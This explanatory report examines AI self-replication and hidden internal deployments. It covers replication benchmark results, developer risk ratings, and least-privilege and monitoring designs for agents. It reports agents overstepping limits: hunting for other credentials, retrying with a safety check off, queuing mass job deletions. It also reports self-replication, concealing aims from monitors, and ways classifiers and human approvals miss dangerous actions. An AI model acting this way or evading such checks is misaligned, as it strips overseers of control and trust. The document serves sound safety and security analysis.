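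A model can score well on each step and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. RepliBench scores each step separately, so it cannot show whether a model would complete the full sequence.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that covered a longer part of the route in one run. Palisade Research told each agent to break into a second machine, copy a model and its scaffold there, and get the copy to answer requests. Some open models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because their own weights were on their developers' servers, where the researchers could not reach them.

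| Model acting as the agent | Release | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

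The third column is the better measure of ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Among the open models, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of the runs where it did not refuse, using a single GPU. In a separate demonstration, one instruction to that model led to a chain of copies across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

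The conditions were easy. Each target had one known type of weakness, had no defences, and held the login details the agent needed. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and supplied machines with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The open model's files totalled about 119 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a multi-terabyte model, and no egress limit slowed the transfer. The agents also didn't have to pay for anything.

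The experiment covers only part of the first column of the table of conditions. It supplied the weights, the way out and the hardware, and tested whether an agent could gain access and install a working copy. It is still strong evidence about installation, which AISI had found to be a weak point in mid-2025. In a few runs, agents downloaded the open model from a public website instead of copying the local files. An egress limit cannot prevent that, but the agent gets a copy of a public model, not the developer's best one.

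Developers' safety policies now give less weight to autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, later reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the capability thresholds for its ASL-3 standard. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

### What is missing for the internal route

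None of these works gives a comparable score for launching an internal copy, and Anthropic's 2025 and April 2026 documents contain no measured success rate for it. In 2025, Anthropic had no direct evaluations of weight theft either and relied on judgement. It thought it unlikely but not impossible that an Opus 4 agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get the weights out before someone stopped it.

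The later stages of the Palisade experiment provide some indirect evidence about running a complete instance. Once an agent had full control of a machine with suitable GPUs, it had to find the model files, copy them, start the serving software and get an answer. Opus 4 produced a working copy in 2 of 36 such runs, Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37 and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 35. The task would be harder with a company's largest model, which would need many more chips and specialised software. But inside the company that software would already be in place, and an agent that works with it every day might know it well.

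Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which used a setting closer to the inside of a company. Models had access to cluster-management software, and over half of them tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. The study tested whether models try to replicate, so it does not show that they could do so at a developer without the developer's safety measures applying.

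Of the conditions for a hidden copy, keeping the safety measures from applying to it has the least public evidence. Anthropic has tested a related skill by asking models to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. Opus 4 did badly, and when it reasoned in writing it could not avoid mentioning the side task, though Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview appeared more reliable than earlier models at keeping hidden aims out of its written reasoning. Neither finding comes from a test of whether a model could start an unmonitored copy on a company's cluster.

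This gap exists partly because researchers can study an escape with open models and rented machines, while a realistic test of the internal route needs the developer's own network or a close imitation of it. A company also might not want to publish the result. For a privileged client, a test of ability might not add much, because writing a scaffold is easy for models that already write most of their developer's code. The main unknown is therefore whether any identity an agent could use is exempt from the checks. A company can look for such identities in its own access records without running a model.

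## What would a hidden internal copy still lack, and how do developers rate the risk?

A copy that has started running has not yet harmed anyone. It has to keep running for long enough to achieve something, and what it achieves has to be harmful. The chance that a hidden copy ends in serious harm is therefore a product of four probabilities:

$$P = p_{\text{attempt}} \times p_{\text{launch}} \times p_{\text{survival}} \times p_{\text{harm}}$$

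Each step depends on the earlier ones. An internal copy can be easier to launch than an escape because it needs less access. It loses some of that advantage once it is running, because the company it is hiding from owns the machines.

### Keeping the copy running

A developer that finds a hidden copy can reclaim its chips, cancel the identity it uses or shut down the whole cluster. A privileged client is the easiest kind to stop because cancelling one credential cuts its scaffold off from the model. After a full shutdown, the copy may start again when the cluster does, so staff also have to find the account or altered code that launched it.

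An escaped copy is out of the company's reach, but it has to pay for its own compute. Anthropic (2025) expected that an escaped Claude Opus 4 would struggle to deal with a compute provider and sources of money without arousing suspicion. In February 2026, Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an escaped Opus 4.6 would shut down from lack of funds or technical errors, even if nobody tried to stop it.

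An internal copy has no bills to pay, but a complete instance takes chips that other people want. Anthropic said in April 2026 that chips suitable for running models are extremely valuable and that many of its staff might notice and investigate unwanted use of them, while only a moderate number might notice large amounts of unwanted traffic from a privileged client. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples would occupy more than 25 chips, and somebody would probably notice they were missing. A single client that wrote as much as one of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would add only about 0.003% to total traffic, too little to stand out, so the company would have to check who is sending requests to find it.

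A complete instance might not look strange either. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models it does not intend to release. An engineer who came across an unfamiliar model on the cluster might reasonably assume a colleague was testing it.

In 2025 Anthropic also relied on the person whose permissions the agent had used to notice such a process. It believed ordinary cluster security would make it very difficult to launch a long-running process that this person wouldn't routinely see. This is more convincing when someone runs one agent than when their agents start sub-agents. In the accident with the deleted jobs, staff discovered the sub-agents only because of the damage.

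The longer a copy runs, the more chances people have to find it. If the chance of discovery is *d* each day, the chance that the copy survives *t* days is

$$S(t) = (1-d)^t$$

If the chance of discovery were 2% a day, the copy would go undetected for three days about 94% of the time, but for 90 days only about 16% of the time. The daily chance should also rise, because a long-running copy will encounter safeguards added after it started. Anthropic argued that each attempt to get past a new safeguard would be another chance to catch the copy, and that Mythos Preview probably could not act coherently and covertly for months.

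The formula treats every day as a new chance to detect the copy, which may be too optimistic. A copy running somewhere that nobody checks is no more likely to be found on the 90th day than on the first, and it could last until someone changes what the company checks.

### What could a short-lived copy achieve?

Shlegeris answered the point about persistence with the example of a copy that has ten GPUs for one hour and uses them to seek a longer-lasting deployment. If the copy had a 2% chance of being discovered each day, its chance of being discovered within that hour would be less than 0.1%. A copy therefore does not need a secure place on the cluster at the start if it can get one quickly.

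How much a hidden copy could obtain in an hour depends on its account. The company's safety measures do not apply to a rogue deployment, but ordinary permissions still do. If the account cannot reserve more chips or give anyone new access, it still cannot do so when unmonitored. The copy could, however, look for a forgotten credential without a monitor reading its reasoning. Shlegeris's reply is much stronger for an agent whose account already has wide effective access than for one whose account can reach almost nothing.

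Anthropic partly accepted the point in April 2026. It thought its automated monitoring was somewhat likely to catch at least one attempt to set up a hidden deployment before a model used a lasting one to cause harm in another way. It saw the main remaining risk as a fast attack, such as the theft of weights, that could do great damage before anyone reacted. A hidden copy could therefore be a step toward an escape rather than an alternative to it.

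Catching an attempt also requires human reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, by August Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 records of agents' work each week, which automatic filters had selected as the most concerning. That may be enough if the filters work well, but it means detection depends mostly on them.

Anthropic's assessment of hidden internal copies covers only persistent ones. Since 2025, Anthropic has counted copies that last less than a few days under another pathway, the targeted undermining of safety research. In April, it considered monitoring a moderately strong defence on that pathway but a weak one against persistent copies. One reason for the stronger rating was that staff could reverse most of the harm to safety research if they caught it reasonably quickly.

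This reasoning works for a copy that spends an afternoon tampering with an experiment, since researchers can run the experiment again, but not for one that spends the afternoon setting up a lasting deployment for itself, which staff would then have to find. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the August 2026 report. He agrees that Anthropic would probably detect a persistent internal deployment "as defined", because the definition is so strict, but says that the catch is obvious. Presumably he means that a deployment could fall short of the definition and still do serious damage.

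### From a running copy to harm

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that an internal copy poses a significant risk only if the model can keep operating effectively. It did not expect the most likely kinds of internal copy to make the weights much easier to steal. An escape adds some risk even if the copy never manages to do anything, because the weights are then on an outside server that criminals may find easier to break into.

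In April, Anthropic nevertheless judged that the potential for major or irreversible harm from a successful escape appeared low compared with most of the other pathways it had examined. It also said that the reduction in risk from catching the model attempting an escape arguably outweighed the damage from a successful one. This makes sense if the company would learn a great deal from a failed attempt and an escaped Mythos Preview could do little. The argument weakens as models get better at supporting themselves outside the company.

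Anthropic made no such claim about internal copies, and wrote that "even one successful launch could have serious consequences". For several other pathways, such as hidden flaws in the company's code, it expected that catching a small percentage of attempts would be enough, because staff would then search for the rest. Catching only a few attempts is less reassuring when a single missed one produces a copy that can keep working unmonitored.

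A hidden copy's behaviour would depend partly on the instructions it starts with. In Anthropic's automated tests in 2025, Opus 4 tried to escape only in unusual situations, where many messages had led it to believe that escaping was the ethical choice. But in tests where it was already running on an outside server with altered standing instructions, it was very likely to continue with whatever goals those instructions set, and it seemed unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened. Anthropic could not rule out the same behaviour in an internal copy. A model's reluctance to start a rogue deployment is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it were already in one.

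The instructions may be harmless. For example, if an agent set up a copy to get around a rate limit, the copy would probably continue the agent's task. In April, Anthropic had no evidence that Mythos Preview would use a hidden deployment to cause other kinds of harm, especially over a long period.

A hidden copy also has to act through systems that other people use. Its proposed changes to shared code go through the same review as an authorised agent's, and a second employee may refuse its requests for sensitive access. The copy escapes only the checks on its own text and tool calls, so a company that relies mostly on those checks is at greater risk from a hidden copy than one that also protects the systems it could damage.

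### What Anthropic's ratings measure

For each pathway, Anthropic lists "mitigating factors", which are reasons to expect that the pathway will not lead to major harm. It rates each factor as weak, moderate or strong according to how much it adds to the company's confidence. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the ratings in the same way in its review of the February report on Opus 4.6. A "weak" rating for monitoring means that monitoring provides little reassurance, not that the risk is small or that harm is likely.

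The last column of the table shows the April 2026 ratings, next to those for two earlier models. A dash means Anthropic did not list the factor separately for that route.

| Mitigating factor | Opus 4, 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escape** | | | |
| Model unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring and chance of detection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
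| Limited stakes if it succeeds | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security of the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak, rated together with other blocking measures and later review |
| Limited ability to keep itself going outside | Moderate | Weak | – |
| **Persistent internal copy** | | | |
| Model unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Model unlikely to use the copy for harm | – | – | Moderate |
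| Limited ability to launch or use a copy | Moderate | – | – |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| People watching the use of compute | Weak | Weak | Weak |

In the April column, every factor rated moderate concerns the model's inclinations or the stakes, while everything Anthropic does to prevent or detect either route is rated weak. Anthropic's confidence about both routes therefore depended mainly on its judgement that Mythos Preview would not try to escape or misuse a hidden copy, and that an escape would not matter very much.

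Anthropic was less sure it could rule out the model trying to set up an internal copy than trying to escape, because an agent might set up a copy just to finish its work. Escaping for the same purpose would be a far more extreme violation, and Anthropic thought it unlikely.

This concern arose because Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. It was usually open about doing so. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions in a million. That rate is very low, but an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task, and the figure includes only cases the monitoring found.

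The ratings are informed judgements. Anthropic had not tested the sandboxes and automatic blocks around its most autonomous agents against any of these pathways. As of February, it had tested parts of its automatic monitoring but not the whole system end to end. Anthropic also gives no rule for combining the ratings, so readers cannot turn two moderate factors and two weak ones into a probability. The table doesn't show whether Anthropic thinks an escape or an internal copy is more dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had no confident ranking of the pathways by expected harm.

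### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these assessments, done as practice for possible later obligations under the company's safety policy. It rated the risk that misaligned actions by Opus 4 would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's company-wide risk report that month gave the same overall rating. In April the rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

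The reasons behind this nearly constant wording changed a good deal. Monitoring and detection went from a strong factor against escape to a weak one within about six months. In 2025 Anthropic thought Opus 4 would very likely have to make an escape attempt obvious in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Mythos Preview seemed better at keeping its aims out of its written reasoning.

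Anthropic's case for low risk also came to depend less on the limits of the model's abilities and more on what the model was unlikely to do. In 2025, those limits were a moderate factor against both routes. By April, Anthropic no longer listed them separately for either, although it still thought that running a self-sufficient operation outside the company was near or beyond what the model could do.

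The overall ratings are hard to compare because Anthropic changed what it was rating. The 2025 and February 2026 reports covered catastrophic outcomes, while the April document covered "significantly harmful outcomes". Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in the threat in February, but excluded honest mistakes in April. The 2025 report named leaks of sensitive information as the pathway with the weakest safeguards and the most likely source of a significant incident, but the 2026 lists of pathways do not include such leaks.

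Anthropic had warned in April that the rating might not stay so low. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but it thought the same rigour would be insufficient for much more capable models. A much stronger model with similar inclinations would probably get a higher risk rating even with equally good safeguards.

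Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk to "low" in August 2026, citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The assessment covered Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The change therefore seems to reflect doubt about the whole argument more than any new finding about hidden copies or escapes.

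On those two routes, Anthropic argued in August that it would probably detect an attempt and limit the harm. Mowshowitz was not persuaded that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He also rejected the argument that it could contain the harm afterwards, and saw no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be less than quite bad. His objection concerns the limited stakes of an escape, the factor that had stayed at "moderate" since 2025. Anthropic has not tested that factor by letting a model escape, so it has to infer the stakes from what the model can do in other settings. That inference was safer for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, than it is for a model stronger than Mythos 5.

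Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so he and Anthropic could choose different words and still expect much the same thing to happen.

### Outside reviews and other developers

Anthropic published its 2025 pilot with an internal review and an independent one by METR, which also reviewed the February report on Opus 4.6. METR seriously disagreed with a separate argument in Anthropic's company-wide risk report, also from February, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion, even though Anthropic had given METR additional non-public material.

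That disagreement shows that an informed outsider may find the reasoning behind a "very low" from Anthropic insufficient. However, it was not about escapes or hidden copies, and a poorly supported conclusion can still be correct. Outside review would have been especially useful in August, when the company used a new and more formal argument about misalignment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought it should at least request one next time.

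Anthropic's ratings also depend on its own models and practices. In April, Anthropic said that its assessment would hold for the whole industry if every AI developer had similar ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta run other models on other clusters, so Anthropic's "very low" rating cannot replace an assessment of their risk. An outsider applying the same reasoning to one of those companies would need to know how much of its agents' work it monitors, who would notice missing accelerators and how quickly it can cancel an agent's identity.

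## How can permissions be cut to what an agent's task needs?

A company can remove many of the ways an agent could act beyond its task by applying least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder described this rule in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

An agent could in principle work with far fewer permissions at any moment than the person who started it, because its task may be as narrow as explaining one crash, while an engineer's account has to cover months of varied work. An agent can also request access separately for each step, hundreds of times a day if necessary, which employees would not tolerate.

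### Fitting access to one task

Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability". An agent that works under an engineer's account is the same principal as the engineer, so each agent should have its own identity.

Permissions are easiest to limit for an agent with a fixed duty. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, recommends a service account with no human identity attached for agents that do only one thing, such as reviewing code. Permissions are harder to limit for an agent that works on whatever an engineer asks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, the usual identity standards are designed for predictable software and a single authenticated principal. An agent working for someone involves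 two principals, the agent and that person, so the agent's identity should also record whom it is working for.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes several agents that held one person's credentials but took requests from anyone allowed on the internal network. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found these agents and recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it. The user's permissions are then an upper limit, and the agent should get only the ones its task needs.

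An agent's credentials should last only as long as its task. NVIDIA's team advises giving the agent a short-lived token and revoking it as soon as the work is done. With an expiry time alone, a one-hour token stays valid for 40 minutes after the agent finishes a 20-minute task. On a day-long task, the system that renews the token can check at each renewal that the task is still open. The Frontier Model Forum calls this approach "adaptive least privilege" and considers it promising but unsettled, because granting permissions afresh is awkward for work that recurs every day.

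A company should also grant permissions to read, write and execute separately. An agent that diagnoses a fault mainly needs to read. But the separation fails if another program later runs a file that the agent can change, as in the chain through the build pipeline. NVIDIA therefore recommends letting an agent write only to folders from which nothing runs. A coding agent cannot keep to this restriction for long because its code has to run somewhere, but a separate account with few permissions can run it.

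Programmers often pass a password to a program through its environment settings. This is reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but an agent's commands can read the same settings. NVIDIA's team found that blocking network traffic was not enough to protect secrets, because some agents revealed them in conversation. An agent can't reveal the password if a broker holds it instead. The agent sends its request without a password, and the broker, which runs elsewhere, checks the request, adds the password and forwards the request to the service. The agent can still make any request the broker accepts, so the broker needs to check what the task allows as well as which agent is asking.

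When an agent starts sub-agents, each should get no more than a subset of its parent's permissions. For an agent that works on behalf of a person, the limits fit together like this, where each *P* is a set of permissions:

$$P_{\text{sub-agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

The agent gets only permissions that the user has and the task needs. If it has a budget, such as a limit on how many jobs it can run at a time, it has to divide that budget among its sub-agents instead of copying it to each one. Otherwise, an agent limited to four jobs at a time could start ten sub-agents that run 40 at a time. Sub-agents should also keep any automatic checks that apply to the parent. The sub-agents in the incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 ran with their permission checks turned off.

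An agent can do some tasks that use a model's weights without having access to the weight files. It can work through what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "protected subsystem", a set of procedures that other programs can call only at designated entry points and that alone can reach the data inside. Examples are a service that loads a checkpoint, runs a test and returns the scores, and Tinker, which offers a few training operations.

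Two-party approval can cover actions that the company cannot undo, such as copying weights off the network, overwriting the only copy of a checkpoint or giving someone lasting access. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. A company can reduce the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. For example, if the cluster saves a checkpoint before stopping a job, the company loses a few minutes' work instead of a day's.

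### Why did the loss rise?

The training run that went wrong overnight is a good test of these rules because the agent needs several kinds of access to investigate it. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, normally falls during training. In this invented case, it starts rising at 2:10 a.m. The table shows what the agent could access through the engineer's account and through a set of permissions made for the investigation.

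| Resource | With the engineer's account | With scoped permissions | Where the scoped agent gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Reads the logs of every run in her department | Reads this run's logs | Another team saw the same fault last month |
| Training code | Reads and edits several projects | Reads the version this run uses and proposes changes to a copy | The fault is in a library outside the project |
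| Training data | Reads and changes all the team's datasets | Reads what the run used in the six hours around the rise | The error entered the data earlier |
| Checkpoints | Loads them in jobs with any code | Asks a replay service to resume training from one and return the loss | The test needs new code |
| Cluster | Starts, stops and deletes any of the team's jobs | Requests up to four short replays and stops only those | The faulty run continues until someone pauses it |
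| Time | Until the engineer changes jobs | Until the investigation closes, or eight hours | The work takes longer |

The agent starts with the logs and code history. Nobody changed the code that day, but at two o'clock the run began training on a new set of documents. The agent reads a sample and finds thousands of garbled pages. It then asks the replay service to resume training twice from the one o'clock checkpoint, once with the new documents and once without them. The loss rises only in the replay that includes them. The agent proposes leaving them out, and the engineer agrees and restarts the run.

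The scoped permissions were enough. With the engineer's account, the agent could have restarted the run, which might have saved a few minutes. It could also have deleted other people's jobs by mistake, or written a job that copied any checkpoint her account could load. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss of this kind during a long session inside the company. Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of containers, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, before an automatic check stopped it. An agent with permission to stop only its own four replays could not have done that damage, even without the check.

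Suppose the loss rises in both replays, so the documents did not cause it. A faulty chip might be corrupting the calculations, but the machines' health records belong to another team. The agent asks for two hours of read access to them, and the engineer arranges it. The records look normal. The remaining possible cause is a mathematical routine in a shared library. To test it, the agent must run altered code on the real checkpoint, which the replay service doesn't allow.

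The engineer could have the new code reviewed and approved for the service, or run the test herself. The agent could also train a small model in a sandbox and test the routine on that, but the fault may appear only at full scale. Any of these options could take hours. If the run occupies 5,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, every wasted hour costs $10,000.

The agent could avoid much of that loss if it could pause the run through a service that saves a checkpoint first, because other jobs could then use the chips. A mistaken pause would waste time but destroy very little. The agent would still have no permission to delete the run or load its weights. A company can freely grant permissions whose misuse does limited, reversible harm, which makes it easier to be strict with the others.

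### Do agents need the access of insiders?

Shlegeris doubts that a developer can restrict most of its agents this way. He contrasts how companies protect themselves against outsiders and against their own engineers. A cloud provider uses fixed, automatic rules to stop customers from opening each other's files, whatever code they run. These rules can cover all customers because customers need only a few kinds of access. Engineers need access that is both wide and fine-grained, so companies rely heavily on other people to review code and approve sensitive commands.

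In his experience, security staff at AI companies often picture agents as outsiders who will work through a small, carefully secured interface. He expects that agents doing the work of engineers and researchers will need an insider's access, which allows far too many possible actions for fixed rules to cover. Like customers, agents would also outnumber the staff who watch them. He isn't sure about this and thinks it is very important to find out.

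People who disagree with him point out that human programmers would also work faster with full control of every server, yet most companies don't give it to them. One role writes code and another approves it. Agents could divide the work the same way. A coding agent could read part of the codebase and test its changes in a sandbox, but only propose them to others. One respondent guesses that at least 80% of the benefit would come from 20% of the access. The agent could request more access when it would help, and a person could decide whether the request was reasonable.

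Roles may also need to be divided more strictly among agents than among people, because agents that run on the same model probably share its faults. A company can dismiss one careless programmer out of a hundred and keep the rest, but a remedy for a shared fault has to cover every agent that runs on the model. Narrow roles limit the damage such a fault can do.

In response to the comparison with human programmers, Shlegeris's side argues that competition pushes companies towards agents that do a whole task from end to end. Wherever an agent lacks access, a person becomes the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if narrow permissions let agents do 80% of the work ten times faster while people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times faster, compared with ten times faster if agents could do everything. When agents are much faster than people, letting them do 80% of the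 work therefore gives far less than 80% of the benefit.

Neither the guess about 80% and 20% nor Shlegeris's expectation is a measurement. The training run supports both sides, since handling the first fault needed only the scoped permissions and handling the second needed access that nobody had foreseen. The answer for a real company depends on how often its agents' work resembles the second fault. A developer could find out by starting agents with narrow permissions and recording how often they have to ask for more, and for what. Even if Shlegeris is right about the hardest work, an agent repairing a test script may not need the same access.

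### What restriction has cost

Anthropic's security effort, which began in April 2026, gives some idea of what it takes to tighten access across a company. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their training work to help, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

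That is a lot of work, but only some of it was for limiting agents. The effort also included blocking outbound traffic from the computing clusters by default, retiring old infrastructure and requiring internal services to verify each other's identity. Much of this work also needs to be done only once, whereas the delay recurs each time an agent lacks a permission.

Evidence on that delay is thinner. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode, which replaces most requests for permission with an automatic check, completed about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopt a new tool early may differ from others, so the figure does not isolate the effect of fewer interruptions. It also reflects the delay from asking people for permission rather than the delay from narrow permissions. An agent with narrow permissions might interrupt people less often than one with wide access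 that must ask before every command.

### When people approve almost everything

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to many small ones.

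Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands in approval prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding exercise. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

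The two barely complemented each other. People caught only six commands that the automatic check had allowed, and 110 got past both.

Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The testers also worked in an artificial project where a mistake would not hurt them, so engineers might check commands on their own cluster more carefully. But the artificial setting does not easily explain the decline within sessions, because it was the same for the early and later prompts.

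The result suggests that two-party approval will work poorly if a company uses it too often. If two people each independently noticed 13.6% of dangerous requests, at least one would notice about 25%. If each noticed 5%, at least one would notice just under 10%. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". People probably do better when they see one request a week and have to read the reason for it, so two-party approval should cover only the few actions that nobody can undo.

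Fatigue also leads people to widen permissions directly. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. These figures cover Claude Code's users in general, and staff at AI developers may behave differently. But they show how a strict default that people switch off can leave an agent with more freedom than a looser one they would keep. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the problem in 1975, when they included ease of use among their principles of secure design.

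### An automatic check before each action

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and by August it was the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder go ahead immediately. A classifier, another model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, checks most other actions before they take effect. When auto mode starts, it also sets aside users' broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

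The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach.

The classifier checks a task before a parent agent delegates it to a sub-agent. This check is needed because the parent's instruction takes the place of a user's message inside the sub-agent's session, so anything the parent requests looks authorised. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and adds a warning to the result if something looks wrong.

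In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In an investigation with 400 harmless actions, the full system would needlessly interrupt the agent once or twice, compared with 34 times for the first stage alone.

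With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something vague as the user's consent. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change does not clearly permit overwriting its history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review where a mistake could do great damage.

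NVIDIA is more sceptical of any defence that relies on a model's judgement. Its red team regularly got past instructions to behave safely, even when a second model was checking the first. The team wants the first defences to be access control, sandboxes and network limits outside the model's reach. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because NVIDIA tested agents against a determined attacker, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from agents trying too hard to help.

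Permissions also determine how much damage a dangerous command can do if the classifier misses it. A command from an agent with the engineer's account may delete her team's jobs. With scoped permissions, the worst command the agent could give the cluster would spoil its own four replays.

### When a missing permission becomes a motive

Cutting permissions can lead an agent to look for more access when it cannot finish its task with what it has. Several cases that Anthropic recorded inside the company began this way. When one agent's login failed partway through a task, it started searching settings files for other tokens instead of asking. Another agent, stopped by a safety check from deploying software, tried again with the check turned off. A third could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. Auto mode is designed to block actions like these,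 and it did block the attempt to publish the report.

The most serious possibility, which Anthropic raised in April 2026, is that an agent might set up a rogue internal deployment to get around a permission or rate limit. An agent could do this without wanting to escape oversight, if its task were too large for its allowance and it could get access to an identity that was exempt from the limit.

Whether a restriction helps depends on what else the agent can reach. As an invented example, suppose an agent with wide permissions tries to overstep in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds half the time, which gives 0.5 successes per 1,000 tasks. Suppose tighter permissions then make it try five times as often. If they also cut its chance of success to 2%, successes fall to 0.1 per 1,000 tasks. But if an old token still opens the same systems and the agent still succeeds half the time, successes rise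 to 2.5. In general, a restriction helps if it reduces the chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of attempts.

Narrower permissions may not make agents overstep more often. Anthropic thought that its sandboxes and automatic blocks made Mythos Preview somewhat less inclined to overstep, provided the model had no consistent harmful goals. It also thought the model could probably bypass at least one of these barriers, as it had bypassed earlier versions for harmless purposes. No published measurement compares how often agents overstep with narrow and wide permissions.

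A company can weaken the motive by giving the agent a legitimate way to continue. In the training-run example, the agent could ask for the machines' health records and explain why it needed them. Auto mode turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the session if no person is available. This prevents an agent from trying workarounds all night. For rate limits, a company could count requests by task instead of by account. A second client working on the same task would then share the same allowance, so the agent would gain nothing by starting one.

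Staff can also create unmonitored agents without meaning to. After the accident with the unmonitored sub-agents, Anthropic said at the end of August 2026 that it was building controls on its internal inference, the service that runs models for its staff, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It did not describe how the controls would work. If the service blocked any session that lacked the required checks, it would also block a client that an agent had set up to get around a limit, unless the client used an exempt identity.

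## Which loss-of-control scenarios remain plausible under each set of permissions?

Restricting an agent's permissions blocks some routes to serious harm but barely affects others. The six pathways that Anthropic examined in April 2026 help distinguish the two. Each is an event that could make a later catastrophe more likely, and Anthropic expected nearly all the risk it was assessing to involve one of these pathways or something similar.

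Two of the pathways are self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue internal deployment. In the other four, the model does harm through the work that people give it:

- Diffuse underperformance on safety research, or sandbagging. The model often does slightly worse than it could, for instance by writing buggy code or exploring unpromising ideas.
- Targeted undermining of safety research. The model interferes with a few well-chosen experiments or systems, so that researchers draw the wrong conclusion.
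- Code backdoors. The model leaves weaknesses in the company's code that later models could find and use.
- Poisoned training data. The model alters data so that a successor learns goals or habits the company did not intend.

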